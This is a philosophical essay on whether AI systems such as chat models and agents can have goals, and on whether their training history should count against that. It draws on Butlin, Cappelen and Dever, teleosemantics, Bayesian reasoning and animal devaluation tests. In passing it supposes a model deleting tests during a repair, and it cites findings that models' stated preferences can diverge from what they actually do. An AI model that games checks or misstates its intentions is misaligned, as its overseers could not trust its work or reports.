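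The baker would also notice if her loaves began to tear and would try a different cut, while a mimic with fixed weights would carry on as before. But Butlin cannot base his argument on this difference, because a player would also carry on as before if engineers stopped its training, and he says that such a system is still an agent. He finds some attraction in an alternative theory, on which agents are things that can learn what is instrumentally valuable. On that theory, the baker is an agent and the fixed mimic is not, but the player would stop being one as soon as its training stopped. The condition would also no longer be etiological, since it would concern what a system can do now.

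### Having a goal in mind

The limits Butlin places on his account bear directly on the baker. The account only distinguishes the standards that govern agents from those that govern other activity, such as a heart's. He calls this "just one of the ways in which human activities can have goals." He says the account does not describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind when acting, or for an animal's behaviour to be goal-directed rather than habitual.

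With this caveat, Butlin is consistent, because his account allows the baker to have good bread in mind however she was trained. But he also concedes that people can have goals in a sense his account does not cover, and he leaves open whether a mimic could too. A critic can cite Butlin to show that a network trained by copying lacks the kind of goal he defines. The critic needs another argument to show that the network wants nothing in the way the baker wants good bread. If that argument required the network to have a particular training history, it would hold the network to a stricter standard, since nobody requires such a history of the baker.

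Butlin's sense of "goal" separates the player from the mimic, but the sense psychologists use when they contrast goals with habits does not. Psychologists may give a rat all the food it wants and then see whether it still presses a lever that used to bring food. If it presses as often as before, they class the behaviour as a habit. Similarly, if engineers emptied the chest in the coin game, the player would keep taking the key until enough unrewarded games had lowered the stored values, and if its weights were fixed it would never stop. The mimic would do the same. By the psychologists' test, both networks act from habit, whereas an R-Max player could change its plan once it had recorded that the chest was empty.

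Butlin also suggests testing his own account by checking whether it counts most animals as agents and excludes most plants, populations and organs. He says that if it didn't, this might be evidence against the account. This is a parity test with animals in place of people, and he leaves it for others to carry out.

### Butlin's later conditions on desire

Butlin has since distinguished goals from desires more sharply. PhilPeople lists his paper *The agency in language agents* and a forthcoming chapter, *Desire in AI*, which considers arguments for and against attributing desires to AI systems. The teaching slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* summarise the conditions he set out in 2024. An agent must be able to produce outputs that its sensitivity to instrumental value can explain. To have this sensitivity, the system must modify itself in response to information about its goals, and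 so become more likely to achieve them over many steps. A single lucky change does not count. This version does not require reinforcement learning, but the mimic presumably still fails to meet it, because its training contained no information about winning.

On this later view, having a goal is not enough for desire. Butlin uses Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, whose mental state makes him turn on radios although he sees nothing good in doing so. The slides list two further conditions for a desire. The system must use it in practical reasoning, and must have acquired it through processes that tend to make its desires coherent. Frustration, for example, leads people to revise conflicting desires, and reflection leads them to endorse some desires and suppress others. The agents in the simulated town of Smallville fail the second condition because their designers fixed their goals.

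The condition on acquisition is also etiological, and Mary Martin, the Parkinson's patient whose medicine made her gamble, is a good test of it. A drug that produces an obsessive urge does not tend to make anyone's desires coherent, so she meets the condition only if it applies to the general way she forms and revises desires. A critic should then ask whether a machine has any such process, not whether the process produced one particular goal.

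Radioman does not support a historical condition either. The problem with him seems to be that his urge has no connection with anything else he cares about. If he came to delight in the sound of radios, he would want them on, even if a blow to the head had started it all. The slides raise the possibility that Butlin tailored the condition on acquisition to exclude language agents.

A 2023 report on consciousness by Butlin and others also ties agency to learning. Its indicator of agency, quoted in *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), is "learning from feedback and selecting outputs so as to pursue goals", and this counts for more when a system responds flexibly to competing goals. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the report considers reinforcement learning enough for the basic form of agency, though the goals come from outside the system, as many of a child's goals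 do.

Butlin gives a system's history less weight when he discusses feeling. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a 2026 talk, he asks what it would take for an AI system to have experiences that feel good or bad. He argues that experiences depend on a system's internal features, and sees no reason to require continuing training by reward. For example, the part of the Go program AlphaGo that evaluates positions does so during play without receiving any reward. A mimic with the same internal features as a system that has such experiences would presumably have them too. Butlin can consistently say this while denying that the mimic is an agent, but he would then have to accept that something could enjoy winning without having winning as a goal.

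### Definitions that look elsewhere than the past

Other recent definitions of agency put less weight on how a system came about. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. If the key no longer led to the chest and the engineers repeated the training, the player would learn to take the coin, but the mimic would go on copying the old recordings. This agrees with Butlin's verdict, but only if the mimic's game changes and its teacher's does not. If both games changed, the recordings would change too, and the mimic would adapt by copying them. The definition also concerns what a system would do, so a network that arose by chance could meet it immediately if it was able to learn.

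*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency as the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently. An R-Max player has something close to this ability. A player trained by Q-learning has only a stored value for each move, so the mimic is no less an agent than that player under this definition.

In *Representation and Agency*, a 2026 summary of his work on AI, Shea adds that agents need ways to stop their goals from undermining each other. A person at a buffet weighs the food against what her friends will think of her, and she has to do so fairly consistently to achieve either aim. Shea says engineers could give a system this kind of coherence through design or training. If either is sufficient, a mimic's coherence should not count for less because the mimic learned by copying.

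Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame of reference. This might explain the disagreement about the mimic. Someone who counts the training process as part of the system sees a difference between the two networks, and someone who looks only at the finished networks may not. But anyone who counts the mimic's training would have to count the baker's too.

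*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) challenges the historical approach more directly, though it is about what a network's internal states represent, not whether the network has goals. It proposes that an AI system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A component's function is its contribution to that use, even if the engineers do not understand it. For example, certain minerals make ancient Roman concrete resist seawater, so they had a function that no Roman knew about. On this theory, if people use the player and the mimic to win the same game, the corresponding parts of the two networks can have the same functions. The paper's main argument is that researchers who study the insides of networks want to predict and fix failures in current use, and a network's training history may be a poor guide to those failures.

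This proposal cannot apply to people in the same way. The baker's employer may use her to make bread, but his intentions do not determine what her thoughts are about. The theory therefore treats people and machines differently, on the grounds that machines are artefacts that people make and use for their own purposes. A critic can dispute whether that reason is good enough, especially for a system that learns and acts with little supervision.

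## Chat models denied goals because of how they were trained

Chat models such as ChatGPT learn partly like the mimic and partly like the player. They first learn to predict human-written text. Developers then usually train them with rewards, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model with only the first kind of training would presumably not be an agent on Butlin's account. Other critics say that even RLHF does not give a model goals.

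### What two published denials demand

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, compare seven stages in the way people and language models reach judgements. At the fourth stage, emotions, motives and goals guide people, while a model only calculates how probable each next word is. They grant that RLHF makes a model behave as if it had preferences, but they think it "merely adjusts statistical tendencies" and creates nothing in the model that resembles a desire or a purpose. They say human motives often go back to concerns that evolution shaped, such as the fear of death and the wish to leave a legacy.

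They do not say exactly what history a goal needs. They might require an evolutionary origin, but they claim only that human motives *often* have one, and if every goal needed its own, the stamp collector's would not count. They also stress that the rewards in RLHF are "externally specified", but so was the praise of the father who taught his daughter chess, and she still wants to win. They may instead mean that adjusting tendencies can never create a goal. But praise also makes some behaviour more likely by strengthening connections in a child's brain, and a description of the changes in those connections would not mention goals either.

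The remaining claim is that RLHF creates no internal states resembling desires. This may be true, but it concerns what a model is like after training, so the evidence has to come from the model's behaviour or inner workings. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also give reasons unrelated to history, for example that a model has no emotions and nothing at stake when it makes a mistake.

In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues made a more specific demand in a paper that compared language models to parrots. They held that a model's text has no "communicative intent" behind it because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener", as quoted by Grzankowski and colleagues. The paper is mainly about understanding, but intending to tell somebody something is a kind of goal, so the argument would rule out at least that goal.

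People pass this test if it applies to the learner as a whole. A scholar who taught herself Sumerian from clay tablets has never shared a thought in it with anyone, but she has talked with many people in English. If the test applied to each language separately, she could not mean anything by a Sumerian sentence she wrote. Bender and colleagues can avoid this result by requiring only that a learner has shared thoughts in some language. Chat models still fail that version, unless earning people's approval counts as sharing thoughts with them.

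### Explaining the behaviour without a goal

Grzankowski and colleagues use "superfluity" for arguments that a system's history makes a mental explanation unnecessary, and "exclusion" for arguments that the history rules one out. Critics can base either kind on a model's training or on its mechanism. Most of the examples Grzankowski and colleagues give concern states other than goals.

| Basis | Superfluity | Exclusion |
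|---|---|---|
| Training | A model reports conscious experiences because its training text contained such reports, so we need not suppose that it has any | Coherent text can come from predicting words or from talking with others, and only talking with others produces understanding |
| Mechanism | A model's apparent assertions are successful predictions of the next word, so we need not suppose that it has beliefs | A model may treat pain as a penalty in a game, but it only multiplies matrices, and only a system with a body can feel pain |

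Suppose a user asks a chat model to repair a program. For an hour the model runs the tests, reads the errors and tries one repair after another until every test passes. A critic says the model never wanted the tests to pass, because its training explains everything it did. The critic thinks there is no need to mention a goal at all, regardless of who set it. To support this, the critic must first show that explaining the model's behavior by its training competes with explaining it by a goal.

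Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that they usually do, because "predicting the next word" covers a huge number of tasks. Continuing "2 + 2 =" correctly is a way of doing a sum, and completing an argument about whether Socrates is mortal is a way of drawing a conclusion. To continue an engineer's repair record, a model has to find a step that would help fix the fault. Training might therefore explain the hour's work by having given the model a tendency to pursue such goals.

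They accept that the explanations compete in some cases. A model that learned from people's descriptions of their experiences would produce similar ones whether or not it felt anything. The same seems true of a model that says "I want to help". The hour of repairs is harder to explain this way, especially if nobody has written about that program before.

The critic's explanation, which doesn't mention a goal, is simpler, but simplicity decides the matter only if the two explanations are otherwise equally good. Grzankowski and colleagues think the critic's is often much less informative. "It learned to predict text" would explain the model's behaviour just as well if the model had given up after one attempt or deleted the tests. If we suppose that the model wants the tests to pass, we can at least predict that it will try something else when a repair fails.

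A critic can make a stronger argument by citing particular parts of the training. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) mentions that earlier models praised their users effusively because RLHF encouraged it. But it also finds that language models have strong, stable preferences about how to spend their time, and that developers do not seem to have trained all of these on purpose. For example, the models avoid tedious work, although developers train them to be helpful assistants. In one set of questions, they preferred explaining concepts to coding tasks, despite extensive training in coding. A critic could trace the dislike of tedium to pretraining text, in which people often write about being bored. This would explain where the preference came from, but it would not show that the models lack it.

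*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) offers critics better evidence. It reports a gap between the preferences models express and what they do. The gap was consistent across a range of recent models, though the cost of testing ruled out the newest ones. The paper leaves open whether language models have goals. If a model's preferences do not move it to act, an action-based theory would not count them as desires, whatever the model's history.

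Grzankowski and colleagues argue that critics who still think the two kinds of explanation compete must either accept the same argument against human minds or say why humans are different. Suppose a woman applies to medical school after years of encouragement from her parents, who are both doctors. A full account of her upbringing would explain the application, but nobody would infer that she does not want to be a doctor. A critic would naturally reply that her upbringing explains her behaviour by giving her the desire, whereas the model's training explains its behaviour directly. That may be right, but it is what the critic set out to prove, so it needs independent support, such as evidence that the model only repeats steps it has seen before.

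Some philosophers accept the argument even for humans, because they think the physical causes of an action leave no role for a desire. Their position is consistent, but Jerry Fodor thought that if his wanting something was not literally responsible for his reaching for it, "it's the end of the world". Critics of AI also can't use this position to distinguish people from machines.

### Ruling a goal out

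An exclusion argument against goals in chat models would go like this:

1. Behaviour is evidence of a goal only if the system that produces it has history H.
2. Chat models do not have history H.
3. Therefore, their behaviour is not evidence that they have goals.

Even if this argument succeeds, it does not show that the models have no goals. To show that, the critic would also have to claim that nothing can have a goal without H, which makes the use of history constitutive.

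Grzankowski and colleagues call the prospects for such arguments "bleak". The second premise often requires critics to prove that a model lacks something. Bender and colleagues, for example, say that a language model's text is not based on any model of the reader's state of mind. But the reward in RLHF comes from an estimate of what people prefer, so a chat model could earn more reward by learning to infer what its readers want. The first premise is no easier to prove. Language models plainly have no bodies, for example, but researchers still disagree about whether consciousness needs one.

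This places most of the burden of proof on the critic. Grzankowski and colleagues defend this by treating mental states as a reasonable default explanation when something converses coherently, though good evidence can overturn it. A critic who rejects that default can reply that their opponents also rely on a contested theory, because anyone who says the program repair shows a goal must assume something about what is sufficient for having one.

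Grzankowski and colleagues therefore suggest only that language models may have lean versions of desires, which would meet Fodor's conditions but could lack much of what accompanies desires in people.

### The Anti-Discrimination Response

Cappelen and Dever turn the comparison with humans into a general rule, which they call the Anti-Discrimination Response. Under this rule, a critic who wants to object that a language model lacks something necessary for a mental life should first consider whether any people lack it too, including people with unusual senses, interests, histories and ways of life. If even one person has the mental capacity in question without meeting the critic's condition, they think we should be very sceptical of the condition.

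Cappelen and Dever apply the rule to an argument by Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher who wrote that chat models do not share the "form of life" on which understanding between humans rests. They answer that some people cannot or will not live as most others do, yet still think, act and speak. Bender and Alexander Koller wrote that learning a language relies on noticing what another person is attending to. Cappelen and Dever reply that people may normally learn this way, but it does not follow that every language user must.

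The rule is a parity test with a large and varied sample, and it defeats any condition that requires each goal to have its own evolutionary history or forbids rewards from outside. It has much less force against a mechanism-level condition, which requires only that natural selection shaped the systems that form goals. Every person alive meets that condition, however unusual they are, so no ordinary human is a counterexample. Cappelen and Dever say that a reader "of generous spirit" might extend the rule to imaginary humans, aliens and even ghosts, but leave this open. To challenge the mechanism-level condition, they would need a case like Swampman, an imaginary duplicate of a person that forms by chance, and philosophers disagree about that case.

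The critic still has to explain why an evolutionary past matters to having goals. It isn't enough that everyone has one, because everyone is also made of cells, and being made of cells doesn't matter to having goals.

### Training as a developmental history

Cappelen and Dever also argue that chat models have the kind of history that can give something goals. Two familiar sources of aims, natural selection (as with the heart) and design (as with an orange juicer), don't fit ChatGPT well. It has no ancestors or genes. Programmers wrote the code that trains it, but nobody could survey all the training text or foresee the resulting weights.

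Cappelen and Dever propose a third source of aims, developmental history. In training, a set of weights is scored on some data, and the better the score, the more the next set inherits from it. As in evolution, feedback preserves some features and eliminates others according to a standard of success. They conclude that any concept of an aim that counts the feedback in evolution but not in training is "unacceptably anthropocentric".

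Cappelen and Dever argue partly from how philosophers came to explain aims by evolution. Philosophers started with creatures that clearly had aims, then looked for something in those creatures' past that could explain them. Cappelen and Dever say chat models are further examples of things with aims, so philosophers should look for an explanation in the models' past too. This argument will not persuade a critic who doubts that chat models have aims.

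Cappelen and Dever are right that a critic needs a reason to treat feedback from evolution differently from feedback in training. If evolution creates functions because it preserves what works, then anything else that preserves what works should create them too, unless some further difference matters. Calling the critic's view "anthropocentric" is not quite right, though, since oak trees and bacteria also evolved.

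One possible difference between evolution and gradient descent is that mutations are random and the changes in gradient descent are not. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think this is irrelevant to teleosemantics. They argue that both processes provide a clear sense of a goal and of the difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. They seem right on this point, because a feature's function depends on whether its effects explain why it is there, not on how it first arose.

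Cappelen and Dever's description of training is also rather loose, because each new set of weights inherits nearly everything from the old one whether the score was good or bad. How much this matters depends on whether functions require reproduction. Neander thinks they do, and Garson disagrees.

The best reason for treating chat models and humans differently is that the feedback in the first stage of training rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT came to aim at truth because millions of people were trying to tell the truth when they wrote its training text. But if most writers on a subject repeat the same mistake, a model that repeats it too will predict their text better than a model that corrects it. This supports the philosopher Emma Borg's view that the standard for a language model's output is plausibility,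 not truth. Cappelen and Dever answer that people are often irrational too and still aim at truth. That is a good reply to someone who cites the models' errors, but it does not show that the feedback favoured truth. Later training could favour it, if raters reward correct answers and know which ones are correct.

This objection limits which aims training can give a model but does not show that training gives it none. A more serious difficulty is that Cappelen and Dever use "aim" broadly enough to cover hearts and juicers, which want nothing. Even if training creates aims in this sense, Cappelen and Dever need a further argument that a chat model has goals in the way the stamp collector does. They base that argument on the models' behaviour rather than their history.

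### Whether a model's states are about words or the world

Much of the dispute about training concerns what a language model's internal states represent, a narrower question than whether it has goals. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that a theory basing content solely on evolutionary history is hard to apply to systems that did not evolve. Nicholas Shea's theory relaxes that requirement, and other philosophers have asked whether training can take evolution's place.

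Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that at least some language models have states and outputs with meanings of their own. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) sets out their reasoning about functions. Fine-tuning, the further training that follows text prediction, adjusts a model so that its answers better match the state of the world. This may give the model's text processing a function that involves the world and not just words. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model might even gain such functions from examples within a single prompt.

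*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that current language models have serious difficulty meeting teleosemantics' requirement for a history of selection. According to the paper, a model's states at first represent which words tend to occur together, and fine-tuning then redirects them towards what people believe, as expressed in their writing and ratings. Suppose the raters all think that a bridge opened in 1932, when it really opened in 1931. Training rewards the answer "1932" and not "1931", so it favours agreement with the raters over accuracy.

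*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (Cojocariu 2026) gives a related reason for treating training differently from evolution. Teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals that lack language and were selected for things like feeding and fleeing. Training selects language models for producing adequate language, so any connection they have with the world derives from human raters.

People borrow such connections too. Cappelen and Dever describe Alex, who can think that quarks come in three colours only because she has learned that part of the language. Suppose she is a student who has never done an experiment, and her teachers give her marks for repeating the textbook. If every concept had to be selected through its own contact with the world, her thoughts would be about her teachers' beliefs, not quarks. Cojocariu answers that people already have a connection with their surroundings before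 they acquire language, and that language coordinates with it. Alex could find food and avoid hot stoves long before she heard of quarks. This answer applies the same standard to Alex and to a model that has learned only from text, and it identifies a principled difference between them.

The difference is smaller for models that learn from more than people's opinions. *AI Revealed Preferences* mentions that current models have been trained extensively in coding, with rewards that a program can verify. A model trained this way may earn its reward because its code passes a test. People choose the tests, but whether the code runs does not depend on what a rater believes about it.

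Goldstein and Levinstein think that even text prediction can select for states that represent the world, because representing the world can help a model predict text. A model that has learned some physics will better predict a physics textbook. Their main evidence is an experiment in which researchers trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. The model learned to produce legal moves. The researchers then trained a separate program, or probe, to guess from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong 1.7% of the time.

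The probe might have been computing the board from traces of the moves. To rule this out, the researchers altered the internal activity as if a piece had changed, and the model's choice of moves changed accordingly. This is good evidence that the model itself uses a representation of the board. It is weaker evidence that models represent the wider world, because a list of moves determines an Othello position, whereas no amount of text determines when a bridge opened. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite a study of the language model Llama 2, whose internal activity contained a rough map of real places. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that sharing the world's structure in this way is not enough alone to represent the world, but it still treats such representation as a real possibility for models trained only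 on text.

These results don't settle whether chat models have goals. The Othello model represents the board, but its training rewarded it for predicting the next move in a list, not for winning, and there is no reason to think it wants to win. Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that language models have internal representations, but they think beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act. They find the behaviour of language models in games suggestive but not decisive on this point.

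A model whose states are about human beliefs could still have goals. It might have the goal of giving answers that people will accept, and pursue it over many steps. Anyone worried about AI risk would find this goal no more reassuring than a goal about bridges. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* does not deny mental capacities in general, since it argues that a system can understand without representing the world.

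### Functions that come from deployment

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes basing a network's functions on how people use it, which avoids the dispute about training. On this view, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has answering them as its "deployment function", even if it learned only to predict text.

If fine-tuning favoured agreement with the raters, the state behind the chatbot's answer "1932" did what training selected it to do. On the deployment account, however, that state misrepresents the bridge's date, because it fails to help the chatbot answer factual questions correctly. Cummins's causal-role functions would not give this result, because they lack a standard for what a system is supposed to do, which deployment functions take from the system's users.

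A deployment function is not a goal. One company might use a chat model to give health advice while another uses an identical copy to sell vitamins. The copies would have different functions, but if they received the same instructions, they would work towards the same outcomes. A model could also pursue an outcome that none of its users intended, although on this account it would be malfunctioning. Deployment is therefore an alternative to history in a theory of what a model's states represent, but it gives critics no new reason to deny that the model has goals.

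### How much the same behaviour proves

Training history can also matter as evidence. Suppose that, over a long conversation, a chat model keeps urging a user with chest pains to see a doctor. Either it has the goal of getting him to go, or it has no such goal and merely imitates how people write. If we start out thinking these equally likely, the odds that it has the goal are 1 to 1. By Bayes's rule, we then multiply those odds by the probability of the behaviour if the model has the goal, divided by the probability of the behaviour if it does not.

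The numbers here are invented. If the model had the goal, it would behave this way with probability 0.9. Imitation alone would produce the behaviour with probability 0.6, because the training text contains many worried friends and careful nurses. The odds in favour of a goal therefore rise from even to 0.9/0.6, or 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%.

Now suppose the user's neighbour urges him in the same way. If she had the goal, the probability that she would do so is also 0.9. Without the goal, it is only 0.1, because she would be unlikely to keep up such an effort just by imitating others. The odds that she has the goal become 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. The same behaviour is therefore much better evidence of a goal in the neighbour than in the chat model.

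This difference can be fair, because the same rule applies to both and the numbers depend on what each would probably do without the goal. Human behavior can also be weak evidence. An actor in a hospital drama may beg another character to see a doctor because it is in the script, so his words are weak evidence of what he wants. If a chat model did something helpful that imitation would produce with a probability of only 0.1, that would be strong evidence, and the odds for the model would also be 9 to 1.

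Several weaker pieces of evidence can have the same effect. Six independent observations that each multiplied the odds by 1.5 would bring them to about 11 to 1. But a model that starts a conversation by imitating a worried friend will probably continue in that role, so six messages from one conversation are not independent observations.

The argument for treating the two differently is weaker if imitation training can itself produce goals. A child may begin by copying her mother's concern for a sick relative and end up wanting the relative to recover. If learning to imitate people well tends to give a model some of their goals, its imitation training should also affect our starting odds. If such training gives the goal to three models out of four, the starting odds are 3 to 1, and the same behaviour raises them to 4.5 to 1. If it gives the goal to only one model in ten, the starting odds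 are 1 to 9, and the behaviour raises them only to 1 to 6.

| Case | Starting odds of a goal | Probability of the behaviour with the goal | Probability without it | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 1 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Neighbour | 1 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 to 1 |
| Chat model, if training usually produces the goal | 3 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Chat model, if training rarely produces the goal | 1 to 9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 to 6 |

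Nobody knows what prior probability to assign to real chat models having goals. A critic who says "it only learned to imitate" gives a good reason to discount what a model says about its own wishes. To conclude that the model probably has no goals, the critic also needs evidence that imitation training rarely produces them.

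## Agents and people who take on a goal when asked

A psychologist asks a volunteer to press a key whenever a light comes on. She agrees and does so for the next twenty minutes. An engineer tells an AI agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer and read the results, to fix a program that keeps crashing. The agent reads the code, tries a repair and runs the program again. Before these requests, the volunteer had no interest in the light and the agent was not working on the program.

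Neither goal has its own history of selection, so neither meets a goal-level condition. The stamp collector had at least been praised for years for the stamps she found, but the volunteer presses the key correctly at the first flash, before anyone has rewarded her for it. The agent's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so training has not selected for repairing this particular program.

The volunteer works to bring about the key press even if, as a critic might say, it is only a means to her real, older goal, such as being helpful or earning her fee. The critic could point to an older goal for the agent too. Cappelen and Dever contrast ChatGPT's lasting goal of answering questions helpfully, which they presume reinforcement learning gave it, with passing goals such as winning a game against a user. If the volunteer's key-pressing can get its history from her wish to help, the agent's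 repair can likewise get one from its training to help.

### Choosing to win or to lose at chess

Cappelen and Dever use chess to answer the objection that models never select their own goals. In their example, a user shows ChatGPT a chess position and asks it to decide whether to play on to win or to lose. They think ChatGPT can make that choice and then let the choice guide its moves. It can even have a reason, for example that one option would make the game more interesting.

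One objection is that the model chooses only because the user asked it to. Cappelen and Dever reply in a footnote that the example could easily be changed to give the model further interests behind its choice. More importantly, they do not want to impose on models "conditions so demanding that we don't meet them". A condition that ruled out acting only because someone asked would also rule out the volunteer.

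The footnote deals with the objection about who started the game, but not with whether the model's choice affects its play. The study of models' preferences and incentives found that what a model says it prefers can differ from what it does. For example, a model might say it will play to lose and then make its usual moves.

Chess makes it easy to check whether a model has taken on the goal it was given, because playing to win and playing to lose call for different moves from the same position. When its queen is under attack, a model playing to win will usually save it, while one playing to lose may leave it there. One lost queen proves little, since weak players lose queens by accident. Manoeuvring a reluctant opponent into checkmating it would be much better evidence, since that takes at least as much planning as winning. Imitating recorded games would not easily explain such skilful losing,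 because most of them are between people trying to win.

Cappelen and Dever also asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, what else it wanted. It listed five things, including understanding what users mean and correcting its own mistakes. Such a list is weak evidence, since the model may only be imitating what people say. Psychologists who study animals cannot ask them what they want, so they have developed tests based on behavior.

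### How psychologists tell a goal from a habit

The main test, which the two game-playing networks, the player and the mimic, would both fail, asks whether an animal stops working for a reward it no longer wants. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes the usual design:

1. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Researchers give the rat pellets and inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it sick, so it comes to dislike the pellets. Control rats get the same pellets and injections on separate days and do not connect them.
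3. The rats return to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and the researchers count how often they press it.

The lever must deliver no pellets in the last step. If it did, the rat could learn to stop pressing because each press now brought something disgusting. Without pellets, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately: that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant. If it presses less than the control rats, psychologists conclude that it was pressing to get the food. If it presses just as much, even though it would refuse a pellet, they call the behaviour a habit.

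Bouton and his colleagues used this test on rats that could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was playing. Some of the rats earned about 1,054 pellets by pressing a lever over 66 sessions. In another common procedure, about 360 pellets are enough to create a habit, but these rats still pressed less once they disliked the pellets. The researchers then varied how reliably the tone signalled food. Rats that could earn a pellet during every tone formed a habit, whereas rats that could earn one during only half the tones kept pressing for the food. Bouton proposes that animals pay less attention to what they are doing when the reward becomes predictable.

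The rats' training therefore affected whether they acted from habit. But the researchers knew exactly how they had trained every rat, and they still needed the test to find out which rats were acting from habit. Judging by the amount of training alone would have misled them. They could not have inferred the answer from the rats' evolution either, since rats of the same species differed in whether they formed a habit.

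In this design, a rat might press less because it feels ill, not because it has stopped wanting the pellets. Researchers can rule this out by using two levers that produce different foods. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* reports a test of this kind in which rats ate their fill of one food and then had five minutes with both levers, neither of which delivered any food. The rats pressed less on the lever for the food they had just eaten. If eating had made no difference, a gap this large would have appeared by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. All three treatment groups, including the rats exposed to cocaine, showed the effect, with no significant difference between groups.

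In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, each mouse took the test twice. Before one test, it had 45 minutes to fill up on the flavoured drink it had been working for, and before the other it drank a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had been earning.

*Dopamine, psychosis and schizophrenia* describes almost the same test in people. Participants learn that two actions bring different outcomes, and researchers then make one outcome less attractive. Healthy participants respond more for the other one. The volunteer could take a simple version, and the psychologist could interpret the result without knowing anything about the volunteer's ancestors. Halfway through the session, the psychologist mentions that the computer has stopped recording. If the volunteer stops pressing, she was pressing for the sake of the experiment.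 If she keeps pressing at every flash, the action has probably become a habit.

### What biologists count as a goal

*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) discusses two criteria that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson developed from the reasoning behind these tests. An action is goal-directed only if it depends both on whether the animal currently wants the outcome and on whether the action causes that outcome. To test the second criterion, an experimenter might switch which action produces the food and see whether the animal can learn the change.

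Okasha agrees with critics who find the second criterion too strict, because an animal might act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to work out what causes what. He prefers a vaguer standard, which counts an animal's behaviour as goal-directed if it is so flexible and complex that it can't feasibly be explained without beliefs and desires. For example, piping plovers pretend to have a broken wing when a predator approaches their young, and adjust the display to the predator's position and movements. One researcher concluded that they want to lead the predator away.

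This standard makes it important to look for simpler explanations. *Portia* spiders take long detours to reach their prey, even when they lose sight of it on the way, and they seem to study the ground before setting off. Experiments showed that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision, which happens to lead them to the prey, rather than planning the route. Okasha also cites evidence that people tend from early childhood to see purposes where there are none, so anyone watching an AI agent repair a program has reason to worry about making the same mistake.

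Neither Dickinson's criteria nor Okasha's looser standard requires a behaviour to have a history of selection. A behaviour's goal may even differ from the effect that selection favoured, so identifying that effect does not always reveal the goal. The philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down each day. Experiments with artificial light can show that their goal, in a weak sense that doesn't imply desires, is to keep the light around them roughly constant. Okasha thinks that selection probably favoured the movement because of something that goes with light levels, such as safety from predators.

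A defender of etiological conditions can answer that the way scientists detect a goal need not tell us what a goal is. Okasha himself makes this point against Ernest Nagel, who wanted to define goals by behaviour, partly because we judge by behaviour and cannot see the internal program that supposedly controls an organism. So the success of the devaluation test does not refute someone who thinks that having the right history is part of what makes something a goal. But that person needs a philosophical argument, because the scientific practice of attributing goals does not supply one.

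Okasha looks beyond behaviour because a goal can't just be whatever a behaviour ends up achieving. A salmon, for example, can head for the stream where it was born even if the stream has dried up. He thinks the most promising common feature of goal-directed processes is an inner representation of the goal that helps cause the behaviour. He also finds it plausible that an animal must be capable of some form of learning to have beliefs and desires. This condition applies to the animal as a whole, so the animal need not have learned each goal separately.

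Okasha still treats evolution as evidence. If mental representations cause much of human behaviour, he sees every reason to think the same may be true of some other animals, because they share our ancestry and have similar nervous systems. An AI agent has neither, so a critic can reasonably ask for more behavioural evidence from an agent than from a chimpanzee.

A few scientists deny that even humans have goals. The ethologist David McFarland held that people's belief that they are goal-directed is a delusion produced by natural selection. He applied the same standard to humans and machines.

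### Giving the test to an AI agent

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) proposes judging AI systems by the criteria we already use for people and animals. One of these is intentional agency, the ability to act toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. Building on Daniel Dennett's work, List suggests asking whether we can explain a system well by treating it as such an agent. He adds that judges hold people responsible for crimes without requiring them to have controlled everything that shaped their character. On this approach, the origins of the engineer's agent are relevant only if they help to explain what the agent does.

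Researchers could use the two-lever test to compare the agent with the volunteer and the rat. The volunteer and agent versions in this table are hypothetical.

| Step | Rat | Volunteer | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up two goals | Learns that two levers bring two foods | Agrees to press one key for a red light and another for a green light | Receives two programs to repair |
| Make one outcome less valuable | Eats its fill of one food | Hears that the researchers no longer need the green-light results | Reads in a company document that nobody will use one of the programs again |
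| Remove feedback | Neither lever delivers food | The computer does not react to key presses | The agent gets no test results for either program |
| Measure behaviour | Presses on each lever | Presses of each key | Work on each program |

The document must not tell the agent to stop, because the agent might then stop only to follow a new instruction. The researchers should measure what the agent does to the two programs rather than what it says about them. To check Dickinson's second criterion, they could change which command applies a repair and see whether the agent switches to the new one.

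The studies of models' preferences described earlier partly match the animal tests. To match them fully, researchers would also have to lower the value of an outcome after the agent had started work, then check whether its behaviour changed before it got any new feedback.

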